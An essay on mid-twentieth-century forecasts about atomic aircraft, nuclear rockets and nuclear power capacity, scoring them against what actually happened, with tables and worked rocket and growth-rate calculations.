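In May 1946 the Army Air Forces hired the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation to find out whether a reactor could power a military aircraft. The attraction was range, since a nuclear-powered bomber could take off from the middle of the United States, reach any target by a roundabout route and return without refuelling.

Large aircraft had one advantage over cars because designers could divide the shield between the reactor and the crew. The crew would sit far from the reactor and need thick walls mainly on the side facing it. This saved weight but left the rest of the aircraft in strong radiation, so contractors had to test whether tyres, oils, insulation and electronics would survive.

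In 1951 the work passed to General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, which developed different kinds of engine. In General Electric's direct cycle, air passed through a compressor and into the reactor, where the fuel elements heated it, replacing the burning fuel of an ordinary jet. The hot air then turned the turbine that drove the compressor and left through the exhaust nozzle. Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle kept the air out of the reactor. Liquid metal carried heat from the core to a second loop of liquid metal, which heated the air through radiators inside the engine. The direct cycle was simpler, but any nuclear fuel that leaked from the elements would go straight out of the exhaust.

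Parts of an atomic aircraft worked in two ground tests, but neither machine was light enough to fly. In November 1954 a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced power at the temperatures a jet engine needs during a nine-day experiment. In January 1956 General Electric ran a modified jet engine on reactor heat at a test site in Idaho.

The best-known aircraft of the programme, the NB-36H, carried a working reactor but flew on ordinary engines. Convair had converted it from a B-36 to test shielding, and it made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957. The crew sat in a heavily shielded compartment in the nose while instruments measured the radiation. The Soviet Union later flew a reactor in a Tu-95 bomber for the same purpose. These flights showed that a very large aircraft could carry a small reactor and protect its crew, but not that a reactor could power an aircraft.

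Most of what is known about the programme's schedule comes from *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a 1963 audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks government spending for Congress. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the early work, includes an earlier forecast from the Lexington Project, a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Date of forecast | Who made it | Forecast | Horizon |
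|---|---|---|---|
| September 1948 | Lexington Project | Atomic aircraft achievable by 1963 to 1968, for $2 billion | 15 to 20 years |
| April 1952 | Air Force | Test flight in 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 years |
| December 1953 | Air Force | Bomber possible "by as early as 1960" | about 6 years |
| September 1955 | General Electric | Test flights starting in late 1960 | about 5 years |
| July 1959 | Pentagon research director | Flight at least four years away | 4 years or more |

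In 1952 the first flight of an atomic-powered aircraft was expected in four or five years, and in 1959 it was still expected to be at least four years away. In March 1953 a committee of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had already recommended halving the programme, because neither the technology nor the rate of progress justified so much activity. The next month the National Security Council decided that national security did not require the programme. The Air Force slowed the work, but by the end of the year it was again asking for an atomic-powered bomber.

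In March 1955 it issued a formal requirement for one in service by 1963. Another committee of the same board replied in June that most of the technical aims were attainable but the schedule might slip by three to five years. General Electric set its target dates three months later. The committee was also too optimistic, but its members understood that the reactor, engine and airframe were supposed to be developed at the same time and that a delay in one would hold up the others.

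Changing plans made the delays worse. The programme went through eight sets of aims in nine years, ranging from pure research to urgent weapons development. In Idaho the AEC spent about $8 million on buildings for testing an atomic engine, including a hangar, and finished them by July 1959. Seven months earlier it had decided that no aircraft could make test flights from that site or any other it owned. By October 1962 the buildings had been used only for storage.

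Supporters could argue from this record, with some justification, that bad management rather than physics kept the aircraft on the ground. In May 1959 the AEC's scientific advisers judged that General Electric's direct-cycle engine could fly an experimental aircraft. But in July Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, wrote that after 13 years and most of $900 million, the programme was at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly". He blamed a search for short cuts to an early flight, which had left little money for a reactor that might perform well. The capability forecast was therefore close to coming true, in that it required only one working machine, but the forecast of a useful bomber was much further from being met.

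President Kennedy cancelled the atomic aircraft programme on 28 March 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote" and estimated that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. The programme cost $1.04 billion in total, of which the Air Force paid $518 million, the AEC $508 million and the Navy the rest. General Electric disputed both of Kennedy's claims, according to L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). The company reported in a newsletter, cited in an endnote to an Idaho National Laboratory history, that it was ready for a first flight in 1963.

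These figures broadly support the Lexington Project's forecast of 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. Kennedy's estimate implied a total of at least $2 billion, and General Electric's date was 15 years after the Lexington report. The government stopped the work before the forecasts could be fully tested, but Lexington's, which is the oldest in the table and has the longest horizon, looks like the best.

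### Missiles and submarines

The programme had also lost its purpose. Work on American ballistic missiles began in about 1946 too, and by 1961 a missile could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, with no crew to protect or bring home. Ordinary bombers had improved, and tankers could refuel them in the air. In its post-mortem, General Electric attributed the cancellation mainly to the lack of a specific military requirement for such an aircraft.

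Kennedy's message supports this explanation. It also cut back the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound on ordinary fuel, because missiles would be cheaper and harder to destroy. The B-70 had no reactor to shield. A lighter shield might have got an atomic aircraft into the air, but the aircraft would still have had to compete with missiles.

An aircraft without a crew doesn't need most of the shield, as the editor of *Air Trails* had seen in 1946. The United States tested reactor-powered ramjets, jet engines without a compressor, on the ground for an unmanned missile, then cancelled the project in 1964. Russia has taken the idea further with the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and in October 2025 announced a test flight of about 14,000 kilometres. The missile still has the problem of radioactive exhaust. Woodbury's atomic airliner, which he expected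 in about 1980, would have needed the full shield to protect its passengers.

Kennedy wanted to spend some of the money he saved on bombers on another atomic vehicle, the submarine. He asked for ten more armed with Polaris missiles, which would bring the fleet to 29, and called them "virtually immune" to missile attack because they could hide under the sea for long periods. The US Navy had commissioned the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in 1954, when the Air Force was still hoping for a nuclear-powered bomber by 1960.

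A reactor suits a submarine but not an aircraft, partly because its shield is so heavy. A submerged submarine has to weigh as much as the water it displaces, about 4,000 tons for the *Nautilus*, and designers often add lead ballast to reach that weight. A shield of several hundred tons can make up part of that weight, whereas an aircraft needs lift for every ton it carries. The sea also provides unlimited cooling water and absorbs radiation that escapes through the hull, where there are no people to be exposed.

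A reactor also needs no air, so it can power a submarine underwater for months. Older submarines relied on diesel engines and had to surface or raise a breathing tube every day or so to get the air to recharge their batteries. Navies were willing to pay a great deal for reactors because no other engine of the time could keep a submarine underwater that long.

Merchant ships could carry the weight just as easily but had no such need. The *Savannah*, an American nuclear ship for cargo and passengers, was launched in 1959 and spent much of the 1960s visiting ports to promote peaceful atomic energy. Woodbury's forecast of atomic passenger ships within 10 to 20 years was therefore right about what could be built but wrong about adoption, because the *Savannah* cost more to run than oil-burning ships and shipping companies did not order others like it.

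## Atomic rockets

Engineers built an atomic rocket engine that worked. In December 1967 a reactor for this kind of engine ran at full power for an hour on a test stand in Nevada, and in 1969 a nearly complete engine started 28 times. The first planners had expected flight tests by 1965, but by December 2026 no such engine had flown.

### Dates for the Moon and Mars

The earliest forecasters were confident about atomic rockets because of work on atomic aircraft. In July 1946 R. L. Farnsworth, president of the United States Rocket Society, said that Army reports on atomic aircraft engines should result in rockets reaching the Moon within two years, followed by atom-powered rockets to the planets, according to Bay of Plenty Beacon's *Atom-Powered Rockets to Moon* (1946). A year later the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer gave a much longer timeline. The Age (1947), a Melbourne newspaper, quoted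 him as saying that atomic rockets should make travel to the Moon and Mars possible "in our lifetime", and that the first travellers would circle the Moon and return home. Spitzer, who died in 1997, lived to see three astronauts circle the Moon in December 1968, but their rocket used chemical engines, and nobody has yet gone to Mars.

The first official target dates for a nuclear rocket came from Project Rover, which the AEC and the Air Force set up in 1955. Its planners wanted a device working on the ground by 1959 and flight tests by 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rover* (1961). A Rover reactor met the first target by successfully heating hydrogen in July 1959. By June 1961, however, the planned first flight had slipped to 1966 or 1967, and the magazine warned that budget cuts would probably delay it by another year.

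Rocket engineers and space planners, including those who worked on rival engines, agreed that the engine would work and that space travel needed it. The magazine found "virtually no dissenters" among them. That month Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called atomic energy the most feasible source of power for rockets into deep space (Science News, *Science Past from the issue of June 3, 1961*, 1961). The experts were right that the engine would work, but rocket engineers had no special knowledge of whether anyone would pay for the journeys.

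Project Orion, a plan to drive a spaceship with atomic bombs, had the boldest timetable. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on it from 1958, wrote in *Interstellar transport* (1968) that "our plan was to send ships to Mars and Venus by 1968." He later told the San Diego Reader that "Mars was 1965, if all had gone well" and that he had said Saturn by 1970. Discover's *The Grandest Rocket Ever*, by his son George, gives "Saturn by 1970" as the team's motto. All three are recollections from after the project ended, so they are weaker evidence than a dated plan from 1958 would be, but in each of them the designers expected to reach the planets within about ten years.

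### Why hydrogen makes a fast exhaust

A rocket moves forward by throwing material backwards. In a chemical rocket, the burning fuel supplies both the heat and the material. In a nuclear thermal rocket, pumps push liquid hydrogen through a reactor, which heats it to about 2,400 to 2,700 kelvin (roughly 2,100 to 2,400°C), and the hot gas expands out of a nozzle. The hydrogen doesn't burn, so the rocket carries no oxygen.

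The reactor is actually cooler than the flame in a good chemical engine. A chemical engine can cool its walls while the gas inside stays hotter, but a reactor's fuel has to be at least as hot as the gas it heats, and it has to stay solid. The nuclear engine's advantage comes from the lightness of hydrogen. At a given temperature, light molecules move faster than heavy ones, and the exhaust speed varies roughly as

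√(temperature ÷ molecular mass).

A hydrogen molecule has a mass of 2 units, and a molecule of steam, the main exhaust of a hydrogen-oxygen engine, has a mass of 18. At the same temperature, hydrogen exhaust would therefore be about √9 = 3 times as fast. Real chemical engines run hotter and leave some hydrogen unburnt, which reduces the advantage to about a factor of two.

Engineers usually state exhaust speed as specific impulse, which is the speed divided by 9.81 metres per second squared, the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. The result, in seconds, is how long a kilogram of propellant can produce a thrust equal to its own weight on Earth. The best hydrogen-oxygen engines reach about 450 seconds, and those on Apollo's upper stages reached about 420. Rover's later reactors met a goal of 825 seconds, and the engine that followed was rated at about 840 in a vacuum, so 850 is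 a reasonable round figure for a slightly better one. Specific impulses of 450 and 850 seconds correspond to exhaust speeds of 4.4 and 8.3 kilometres per second.

The rocket equation shows what the extra speed is worth:

change in velocity = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

Leaving a low Earth orbit for Mars takes a change of about 4 kilometres per second. The share of the starting mass that has to be propellant is

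1 − e^(−4 ÷ 4.41) ≈ 60 per cent for the chemical engine,

1 − e^(−4 ÷ 8.34) ≈ 38 per cent for the nuclear one.

A 100-tonne spacecraft would have 40 tonnes left after a chemical burn and 62 after a nuclear one, but both figures include the engine and tanks. The nuclear engine that the United States tested in 1969 weighed about 18 tonnes, while a chemical engine with more thrust weighed under 2. Liquid hydrogen's density is also so low that the nuclear ship's 38 tonnes of propellant would fill more than three times the volume of the chemical ship's 60. On a ship of this size, the heavier engine and bigger tank would use up most of the 22 tonnes saved.

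The nuclear engine's advantage is much greater on longer journeys. A round trip to Mars in which the ship brakes with its engines might need a total velocity change of 12 kilometres per second. With one set of tanks, the chemical ship would arrive home with under 7 per cent of its starting mass and the nuclear ship with 24 per cent. The engine was therefore most valuable for the largest and most expensive missions proposed.

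### Rover and NERVA in Nevada

Los Alamos named its first rocket test reactors Kiwi, after the bird, because they were never meant to fly. The first ran for five minutes in July 1959 at 70 megawatts. Three more powerful versions failed between December 1961 and November 1962, and the first blasted melting pieces of uranium fuel out of its nozzle. Engineers traced the damage to vibration from the flow of hydrogen and ran a redesigned reactor successfully in 1964.

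Meanwhile, Aerojet-General and Westinghouse had begun work on an engine called NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application), with Westinghouse responsible for its reactor. Koenig (1986) reports the main results in *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)*, a history from Los Alamos. The hour-long run of 1967 was at 1,100 megawatts. A larger reactor, Phoebus-2A, ran for 12 minutes at about 4,000 megawatts, more heat than most power-station reactors produce today. A smaller one, Pewee, heated hydrogen to 2,555 kelvin for 40 minutes. The last, the Nuclear Furnace, ran for 109 minutes.

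Sources disagree about how close this work came to a flying engine. Koenig saw "no apparent barriers to a successful nuclear rocket", while The Space Review says that NERVA never produced a flight-ready design or anything near one. NERVA's target was an engine that could run for ten hours and start up to 60 times with 99.5 per cent reliability, but nobody had shown that a single engine could do this. Koenig himself thought that a flight engine would need more tests of its life and consistency. Even so, the physicists' forecast of the machine's capability had largely come true.

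The United States ended the programme in January 1973 after spending about $1.5 billion over 17 years. In 1961 *Air & Space Forces Magazine* had estimated that developing and flight-testing the rocket would cost $2 billion or $3 billion over about five years. The programme therefore never had the funding that the early flight dates depended on.

### An engine without a mission

Rover's purpose kept changing. The Air Force first wanted a nuclear engine as a possible back-up for its intercontinental missiles, but chemical missiles were ready sooner than expected. Planners then proposed it as an upper stage for flights to the Moon, but Apollo went without it. The magazine had estimated in 1961 that an all-chemical rocket would need 10.5 million pounds of thrust at lift-off to land a 15,000-pound payload on the Moon and bring it back, and that two nuclear stages would cut this to 3 million. Apollo's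 chemical rocket, the Saturn V, did the job with 7.5 million pounds, partly because a better flight plan made up for some of the nuclear engine's advantage by keeping the ship for the journey home in orbit around the Moon.

The remaining use for a nuclear rocket was a trip to Mars. In the May 1961 speech that committed the country to a Moon landing, President Kennedy also asked for more money for Rover, which he thought might one day take explorers "to the very end of the solar system". NASA planned a test flight on a Saturn V in 1967. But Kennedy's budget officials and science advisers opposed the flight, according to *Humans to Mars*, a NASA history of Mars mission plans. They pointed to the broken Kiwi reactors and feared that a flight would draw the country into a costly Mars mission. Kennedy postponed the test in December 1962, and President Johnson cancelled it a year later.

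By then the engineers had found the cause of the vibration, and they soon corrected it. The flight test was not reinstated, which suggests that the cost of going to Mars was the stronger objection. In May 1963 Harold Finger, who ran the joint NASA and AEC office for nuclear rockets, had already said the rockets were unlikely to fly until the mid-1970s. Five months later William House, a vice-president of Aerojet-General, still forecast a flight in 1967.

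The nuclear engine cost little compared with a mission to Mars. Boeing estimated in January 1968 that a Mars programme would cost $29 billion. That October the government's Budget Bureau estimated that a landing would cost $40 billion to $100 billion, and judged that nuclear propulsion was not worth its cost for less ambitious missions. Opponents in Congress had cited a figure of $200 billion when they blocked a larger version of the engine, according to *Atomic energy*, a history of the nuclear rocket. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, another history, describes how people could foresee that the NERVA engine would be well tested and ready to fly, but that NASA would have no reason to use it.

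Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V, made the last big attempt to provide a reason for the nuclear rocket. Two weeks after the first Moon landing, he presented a plan for two ships to leave for Mars on 12 November 1981, each with three nuclear stages. He chose the date based on the positions of the planets, but the plan had no funding. A Gallup poll at the time found 53 per cent of Americans against a Mars mission and 39 per cent in favour. Even Senator Clinton Anderson, the nuclear rocket's most powerful supporter, said it was not the time to commit to going to Mars.

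In January 1970 NASA announced that it would permanently end Saturn V production, which left NERVA without a way into space. NASA's acting head, George Low, told senators in 1971 that "NERVA needs the Shuttle, but the Shuttle does not need NERVA". NERVA could not replace the Saturn V because it had too little thrust for its weight. The 1969 engine produced about 25 tonnes of thrust, enough on the ground to lift its own 18 tonnes and at most 7 more, including the hydrogen. The chemical engines on the Saturn V's upper stages produced some 50 times their own weight in thrust. An engine as weak as NERVA for its weight is acceptable in orbit, where it doesn't have to hold the ship up against gravity, but another vehicle has to carry it there.

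Supporters then suggested using nuclear rockets to move cargo between Earth orbits, until analysis showed that chemical rockets would be cheaper. President Nixon's January 1972 budget had no money for NERVA, and the last reactor test took place that summer.

Safety concerns also limited how the engine could be used. In 1961 most of Rover's staff thought that a launch from the ground would be safe enough, even though it would leave the area within a mile radioactive for a few weeks. They expected to launch from platforms off the Florida coast and, if a flight went wrong, to destroy the reactor with explosives or corrosive chemicals. NASA adopted a design for an upper stage that would start only in space, according to its *Rocket Systems Area*. This greatly reduces the danger from a crash on the way up, because a reactor that has never run contains few radioactive products. Radioactive releases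 were harder to avoid in ground tests. Rover fired its reactors in the open desert and let the radioactive exhaust escape. A programme that had to capture and filter the hydrogen would need much more expensive test stands.

### Orion's bombs

Orion avoided the temperature limit by keeping its nuclear reactions outside the ship. The crew would eject small atomic bombs one after another, and each would explode some distance behind the ship. The debris would hit a thick plate at the stern, and shock absorbers would turn the blows into a steady push. The plate would survive because each blast touched it too briefly to do more than superficial damage. The bomb debris could move far faster than any gas from a solid reactor and still give a strong push.

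*Death of a Project* (Dyson, 1965) described Orion designs that would take eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. Nobody built one, though the project spent $10 million in seven years on theory, design and tests of parts. In 1959 a 300-pound model driven by chemical explosives rose about 100 feet, after two earlier models had broken up. Dyson wrote in 1965 that nobody had seriously challenged the technical findings, but three years later he conceded that "nobody can be sure if our schemes were sound". Unlike NERVA's capability forecast, which passed most of its tests, Orion's remains untested.

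In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which made it illegal for an Orion ship to take off or fly. Dyson blamed Orion's end on the Defense Department, NASA and the indifference of scientists as well as on the treaty, which is often given as the only cause. Defense officials had repeatedly refused to expand the project because they saw no military use for it. The Air Force said in 1964 that it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA declined that December, so Orion would have needed another source of money even without the treaty. According to Dyson, NASA's leaders worried that the public would be afraid of a ship full of bombs blowing up over Florida.

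### DRACO and SR-1 Freedom

Later attempts to revive the nuclear thermal rocket ran into the same problem. One ended when NASA again lost interest in sending people to Mars, leaving what Atomic Insights' *U.S. Nuclear Rocket Programs* calls "a technology with no mission". In 2023 NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired Lockheed Martin to build DRACO, a nuclear thermal rocket they planned to test in orbit by 2027. DARPA cancelled it in June 2025.

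Futurism's *NASA Announces Nuclear Mission to Mars by 2028* quotes Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, on the reasons: launch costs had fallen steeply, mainly because of SpaceX, and the case for nuclear thermal engines as the best choice had become "weaker and weaker". A nuclear rocket's main benefit is that less propellant has to be lifted into orbit, so cheaper launches make it less valuable. At roughly $50,000 a kilogram, about what the Space Shuttle cost, the 22 tonnes saved in the example above would be worth $1.1 billion. At $1,500, roughly the price on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, they would be worth about $33 million.

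The United States has flown only one reactor in space, a small electrical generator that ran for 43 days in 1965. NASA has since spent more than $20 billion on at least 12 programmes for nuclear-powered spacecraft, and in March 2026 it blamed the long delay on "an execution problem" rather than the technology, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026). Poor management may well have wasted some of that money, but it does not explain what happened to NERVA, which met most of its technical goals and still had no customer, or to DRACO, whose sponsor said the need for it had shrunk.

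NASA's current project, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, uses a different kind of engine. Announced in March 2026, it is meant to demonstrate nuclear electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates electricity to drive a thin, very fast stream of charged particles. This uses far less propellant than a nuclear thermal rocket but produces much less thrust. The reactor should supply about 20 kilowatts, according to International Business Times' *NASA's SR-1 Freedom Nuclear Spacecraft Set to Launch Ingenuity-Style Helicopters to Mars*. With typical thrusters, that gives a force of about one newton, the weight of a small apple, compared with nearly 250,000 newtons for the 1969 engine.

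NASA completed a major design review in October 2026 and plans to launch the spacecraft in late 2028, carrying three small helicopters for Mars. Idaho National Laboratory is developing the reactor, which will stay off until the spacecraft has left Earth orbit. As of November, NASA had not decided how much power the reactor would produce or how long it would run. NASA plans to run it for a while, shut it down and rely on solar power for the journey to Mars, then restart it after the helicopters have been delivered.

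## Nuclear electricity for everything by 2000

Nuclear power stations, unlike atomic rockets, both worked and found customers. By the start of 1979, 224 reactors were supplying electricity in 22 countries. Governments and international agencies published forecasts of nuclear capacity, most of which were far too high. These forecasts were in megawatts and often for the year 2000, so they are much easier to score than forecasts about atomic homes.

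### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast about nuclear electricity, which contained no number, came from Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman. In September 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives. Earlier in the speech he had said that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition".

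Strauss did not name the source of the electricity, and the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examines the dispute. In 1980 a trade body, the Atomic Industrial Forum, cited a biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son to support the claim that he meant fusion. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme but could not have mentioned it in 1954 because it was still secret.

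The evidence that Strauss meant fission is much stronger. The historian found nothing about fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech, and the speech dealt with the discovery and economics of fission. A few days later, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

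The phrase is a poor guide to what other people expected. Months earlier, the AEC had told Congress that reactors might eventually cost about as much as conventional power stations. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called the idea "a myth", because fuel accounted for so little of a customer's bill. Figures in Euratom's *Bulletin of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1967) support his point about fuel. Euratom, the Community's nuclear agency, expected a large new station to produce a kilowatt-hour for 4.5 mills (thousandths of a dollar): 2.15 for building the station, 0.65 for running and insuring it, and 1.70 for fuel. Free uranium would have cut the cost at the station by 38 per cent, and the customer's bill by less, since that also covers the wires.

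### Official forecasts and the result

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, which Goodman and Krymm wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compiles the official forecasts as they stood after the 1973–74 oil crisis. At the end of 2000, the IAEA counted 438 nuclear plants with a total capacity of 351 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is about the output of one large reactor.

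| Forecast made | Forecaster | Area | Forecast for 2000 (GW) | Actual (GW) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1974, revised | IAEA, most likely | World | 3,600 | 351 | 10 |
| September 1974, revised | IAEA, maximum | World | 5,300 | 351 | 15 |
| December 1974 | AEC | World | 2,450–3,950 | 351 | 7–11 |
| December 1974 | AEC | United States | 850–1,400 | about 98 | 9–14 |
| 1980 | IAEA staff | World | 1,030–1,650 | 351 | 3–5 |

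It would be unfair to judge the IAEA by its maximum, because Goodman and Krymm wanted to know how much uranium the world might need at most, and so assumed that every obstacle peculiar to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. Critics often quote a different figure. *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2007* (Schneider and Froggatt, 2007) repeats an earlier statement that the IAEA forecast 4,450 GW. That is exactly halfway between 3,600 and 5,300, so somebody may have averaged the two. The agency's own "most likely" figure was too high by a factor of ten.

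About two-fifths of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from overestimating total generating capacity. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear stations to make up close to 40 per cent of the world's capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was roughly 3,500 GW, less than the IAEA had forecast for nuclear alone, and nuclear stations made up 10 per cent of it. The forecast was therefore about 2.6 times too high for total capacity and 4 times too high for the nuclear share, which together made it a little over 10 times too high for nuclear capacity.

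Forecasts for nearer dates moved up and then down. These are the American figures for 1980 that Goodman and Krymm collected:

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The United States had about 52 GW in 1980, so the oldest forecast was the closest and the only one that was too low. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* reported in 1967 that the high end of each AEC range tended to become the low end of the next. The forecasters were responding to a rush of orders, and each revision extrapolated that rush further into the future. Forecasters were also slow to lower their estimates. According to ORNL, the government laboratory at Oak Ridge, the AEC's successor in energy research lowered the bottom of the American range for 2000 from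 850 GW to 625 GW in 1975, which was still six times too high.

Opponents of nuclear power made one of the best forecasts. In 1992 the Worldwatch Institute, Greenpeace and the consultancy WISE-Paris predicted that nuclear capacity would be at most 360 GW in 2000, which was within 3 per cent of the actual figure. Their task was easier than that of forecasters in 1974, who had to guess the number of orders for new stations over the next fifteen years or more. Reactors take so long to build that by 1992 nearly every station that could open by 2000 was already under construction.

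### A hundredfold rise in 30 years

A forecast from 1967 shows how much can depend on a growth rate. It said that nuclear capacity in the European Community would rise from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, gives it as an example of an old forecast precise enough to score. If *r* is the yearly growth rate, a hundredfold rise in 30 years requires

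(1 + *r*)³⁰ = 100, so *r* = 100^(1/30) − 1 ≈ 16.6 per cent.

Capacity growing at that rate doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.166 ≈ 4.5 years, or between six and seven times in 30 years.

The Community then had six members. Nuclear Engineering International's *Country averages as at end March 2001* lists 60,152 megawatts of nuclear capacity for France, 22,380 for Germany and 6,019 for Belgium. The French figure leaves out a few reactors, the Netherlands had one small station, and Italy and Luxembourg had none. Together the six had about 90,000 megawatts, a quarter of the forecast. Including the countries that joined later raises the share only to about a third.

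| Growth a year from 1970 | Doubling time | Capacity in 2000 (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6 per cent | 4.3 years | 479,000 |
| 16.6 per cent | 4.5 years | 370,000 |
| 15.6 per cent | 4.8 years | 286,000 |
| 13.6 per cent | 5.4 years | 170,000 |
| 11.2 per cent (about the actual rate) | 6.5 years | 89,000 |

Lowering the forecast's annual growth rate by one percentage point reduces the predicted capacity by 84,000 megawatts, nearly as much as the six countries actually had. Their capacity grew by 11.2 per cent a year for three decades, which is very fast for heavy industry, but the forecast was still four times too high.

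The forecasters probably expected faster growth before 1980 than after it, rather than a steady 16.6 per cent a year. In June 1967 Euratom raised its minimum target for 1980 from 40,000 megawatts to 60,000. Reaching that target from 3,700 in 1970 would have taken growth of 32 per cent a year, after which 9.5 per cent a year would have been enough to reach 370,000 by 2000. A rate of 32 per cent did not look absurd in 1967, because world nuclear capacity had grown almost a thousandfold between 1955 and 1965. But that growth had started from two reactors with a combined output of 7.4 megawatts, and almost any growth rate is possible for a while from such a small base. The six countries reached less than half of the 1980 target.

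### Why the orders stopped

Reactor orders fell in the years after the oil crisis, even though the crisis had strengthened the economic case for nuclear power. Utilities worldwide ordered 52 reactors in 1974, 32 in 1975 and only 9 in 1978, according to *Nuclear Power Development*, a 1980 review for the IAEA by Krymm and Charpentier. Goodman and Krymm calculated that fuel for a kilowatt-hour would cost at most 4 mills in a nuclear station and 16 in an oil-fired one, a saving that would repay the nuclear station's extra building cost within three to four years.

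Krymm and Charpentier concluded that economics could not explain the fall, since nuclear electricity was still cheaper than electricity from imported oil and, in most industrial countries, from coal. They blamed political uncertainty, especially about what would happen to used fuel. But they compared the costs of new stations, and a utility that already has enough stations has no reason to order even the cheapest new one.

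Before 1973, planners in industrial countries expected electricity use to keep growing by 7 to 8 per cent a year, doubling about every decade. Higher energy prices and slower economic growth ended that trend. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) linked the cancellation and delay of planned stations to slower growth in consumption, and showed that the agency had repeatedly lowered its projections during the 1980s. Energy forecasters generally made the same mistake. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a review of long-range American forecasts in which only one came close to actual energy use, and its creators had meant it to show that a future powered by renewables was possible.

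Interest rates rose at the same time. A utility borrows to build a reactor and pays interest for years before it can sell any electricity. If it spends evenly over five years and borrows at 6 per cent, interest adds about 13 per cent to the cost. Over twelve years at 12 per cent, interest doubles the cost. Many American stations finished in the 1980s took about twelve years to build, so delays added greatly to their cost, whatever the cause. Utilities that no longer needed the power sometimes slowed construction on purpose, which raised the final cost further.

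Reactor orders had collapsed before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, so the accident cannot have started the decline. It did lead to new safety rules and stronger opposition, as did the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Chernobyl had a large effect in Italy. Hansard's *European Community Nuclear Programmes*, a written answer to the British parliament, gives an official projection of 33.4 GW of nuclear capacity for Italy in 1990. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactors.

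### Why reactors became so expensive

The forecasts of the 1960s left little room for higher building costs. Euratom calculated that a new nuclear station could compete with fossil fuel priced at 9 dollars per tonne of coal equivalent, and it expected imported fuel to cost at least 10. That one-dollar difference is equal to about a third of a mill per kilowatt-hour. If imported fuel cost 10 dollars, a 15 per cent overrun in building costs would have erased the advantage. In the United States, stations finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those finished in the early 1970s, even after adjusting for inflation.

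Supporters of nuclear power usually blame regulators and protesters. Kenneth Nichols, a former AEC general manager who advised two early stations, argued that changing rules and long hearings made American reactors take almost twice as long to build as those in France, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea. The comparison is good evidence because much of the technology in those countries came from the United States. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also ordered changes to stations already half built, so crews had to redo finished work. But costs had been climbing for about a decade before the accident.

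In 1985 *Forbes* called the American nuclear programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history". Utilities with no experience of such large projects ordered their own variants and started pouring concrete before the designs were complete. Costs also varied greatly among reactors built under the same federal rules. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took about six years and $1.4 billion, while Shoreham on Long Island, a slightly smaller reactor, took more than ten years and about $6 billion. Management was not Shoreham's only problem, however. It also faced fierce local opposition and never entered commercial service.

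The technology may have been part of the problem. Manufacturers moved from reactors of about 200 megawatts to 1,000 within a few years, before anyone had much experience running the large ones, and bigger reactors needed more complicated safety systems. France's experience supports this explanation. Its costs per kilowatt also rose as later designs grew larger, even though one state company built all the reactors with strong government backing, but the increase was much smaller than in America. Most of the American increase from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s came from engineering and supervision rather than equipment. Constant redesign to meet new rules could explain that, but so could bad planning, and the evidence does not clearly distinguish between them.

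### France

France came closest to fulfilling its official forecasts. The projection with a forecast of 33.4 GW for Italy in 1990 had 58 GW for France, which reached about 56. Its state electricity company, EDF, built long series of nearly identical reactors and did not need to persuade private investors. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in Operation and Under Construction, 31 Dec. 2004* lists 59 French reactors with a total capacity of 63.4 GW. They supplied more than three-quarters of the country's electricity.

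French planners overestimated demand as badly as planners elsewhere. In 1973 an official commission forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the country used 430. Global Chance, a French association critical of the country's nuclear policy, says EDF never cancelled an order and was left with too many reactors. French reactors did run at only 70.6 per cent of capacity in the year to March 2001, compared with 87.9 per cent in Germany and 91.2 per cent in Belgium. Maintenance may explain some of the gap, but a country that gets most of its electricity from reactors also has to turn some of them down when demand falls.

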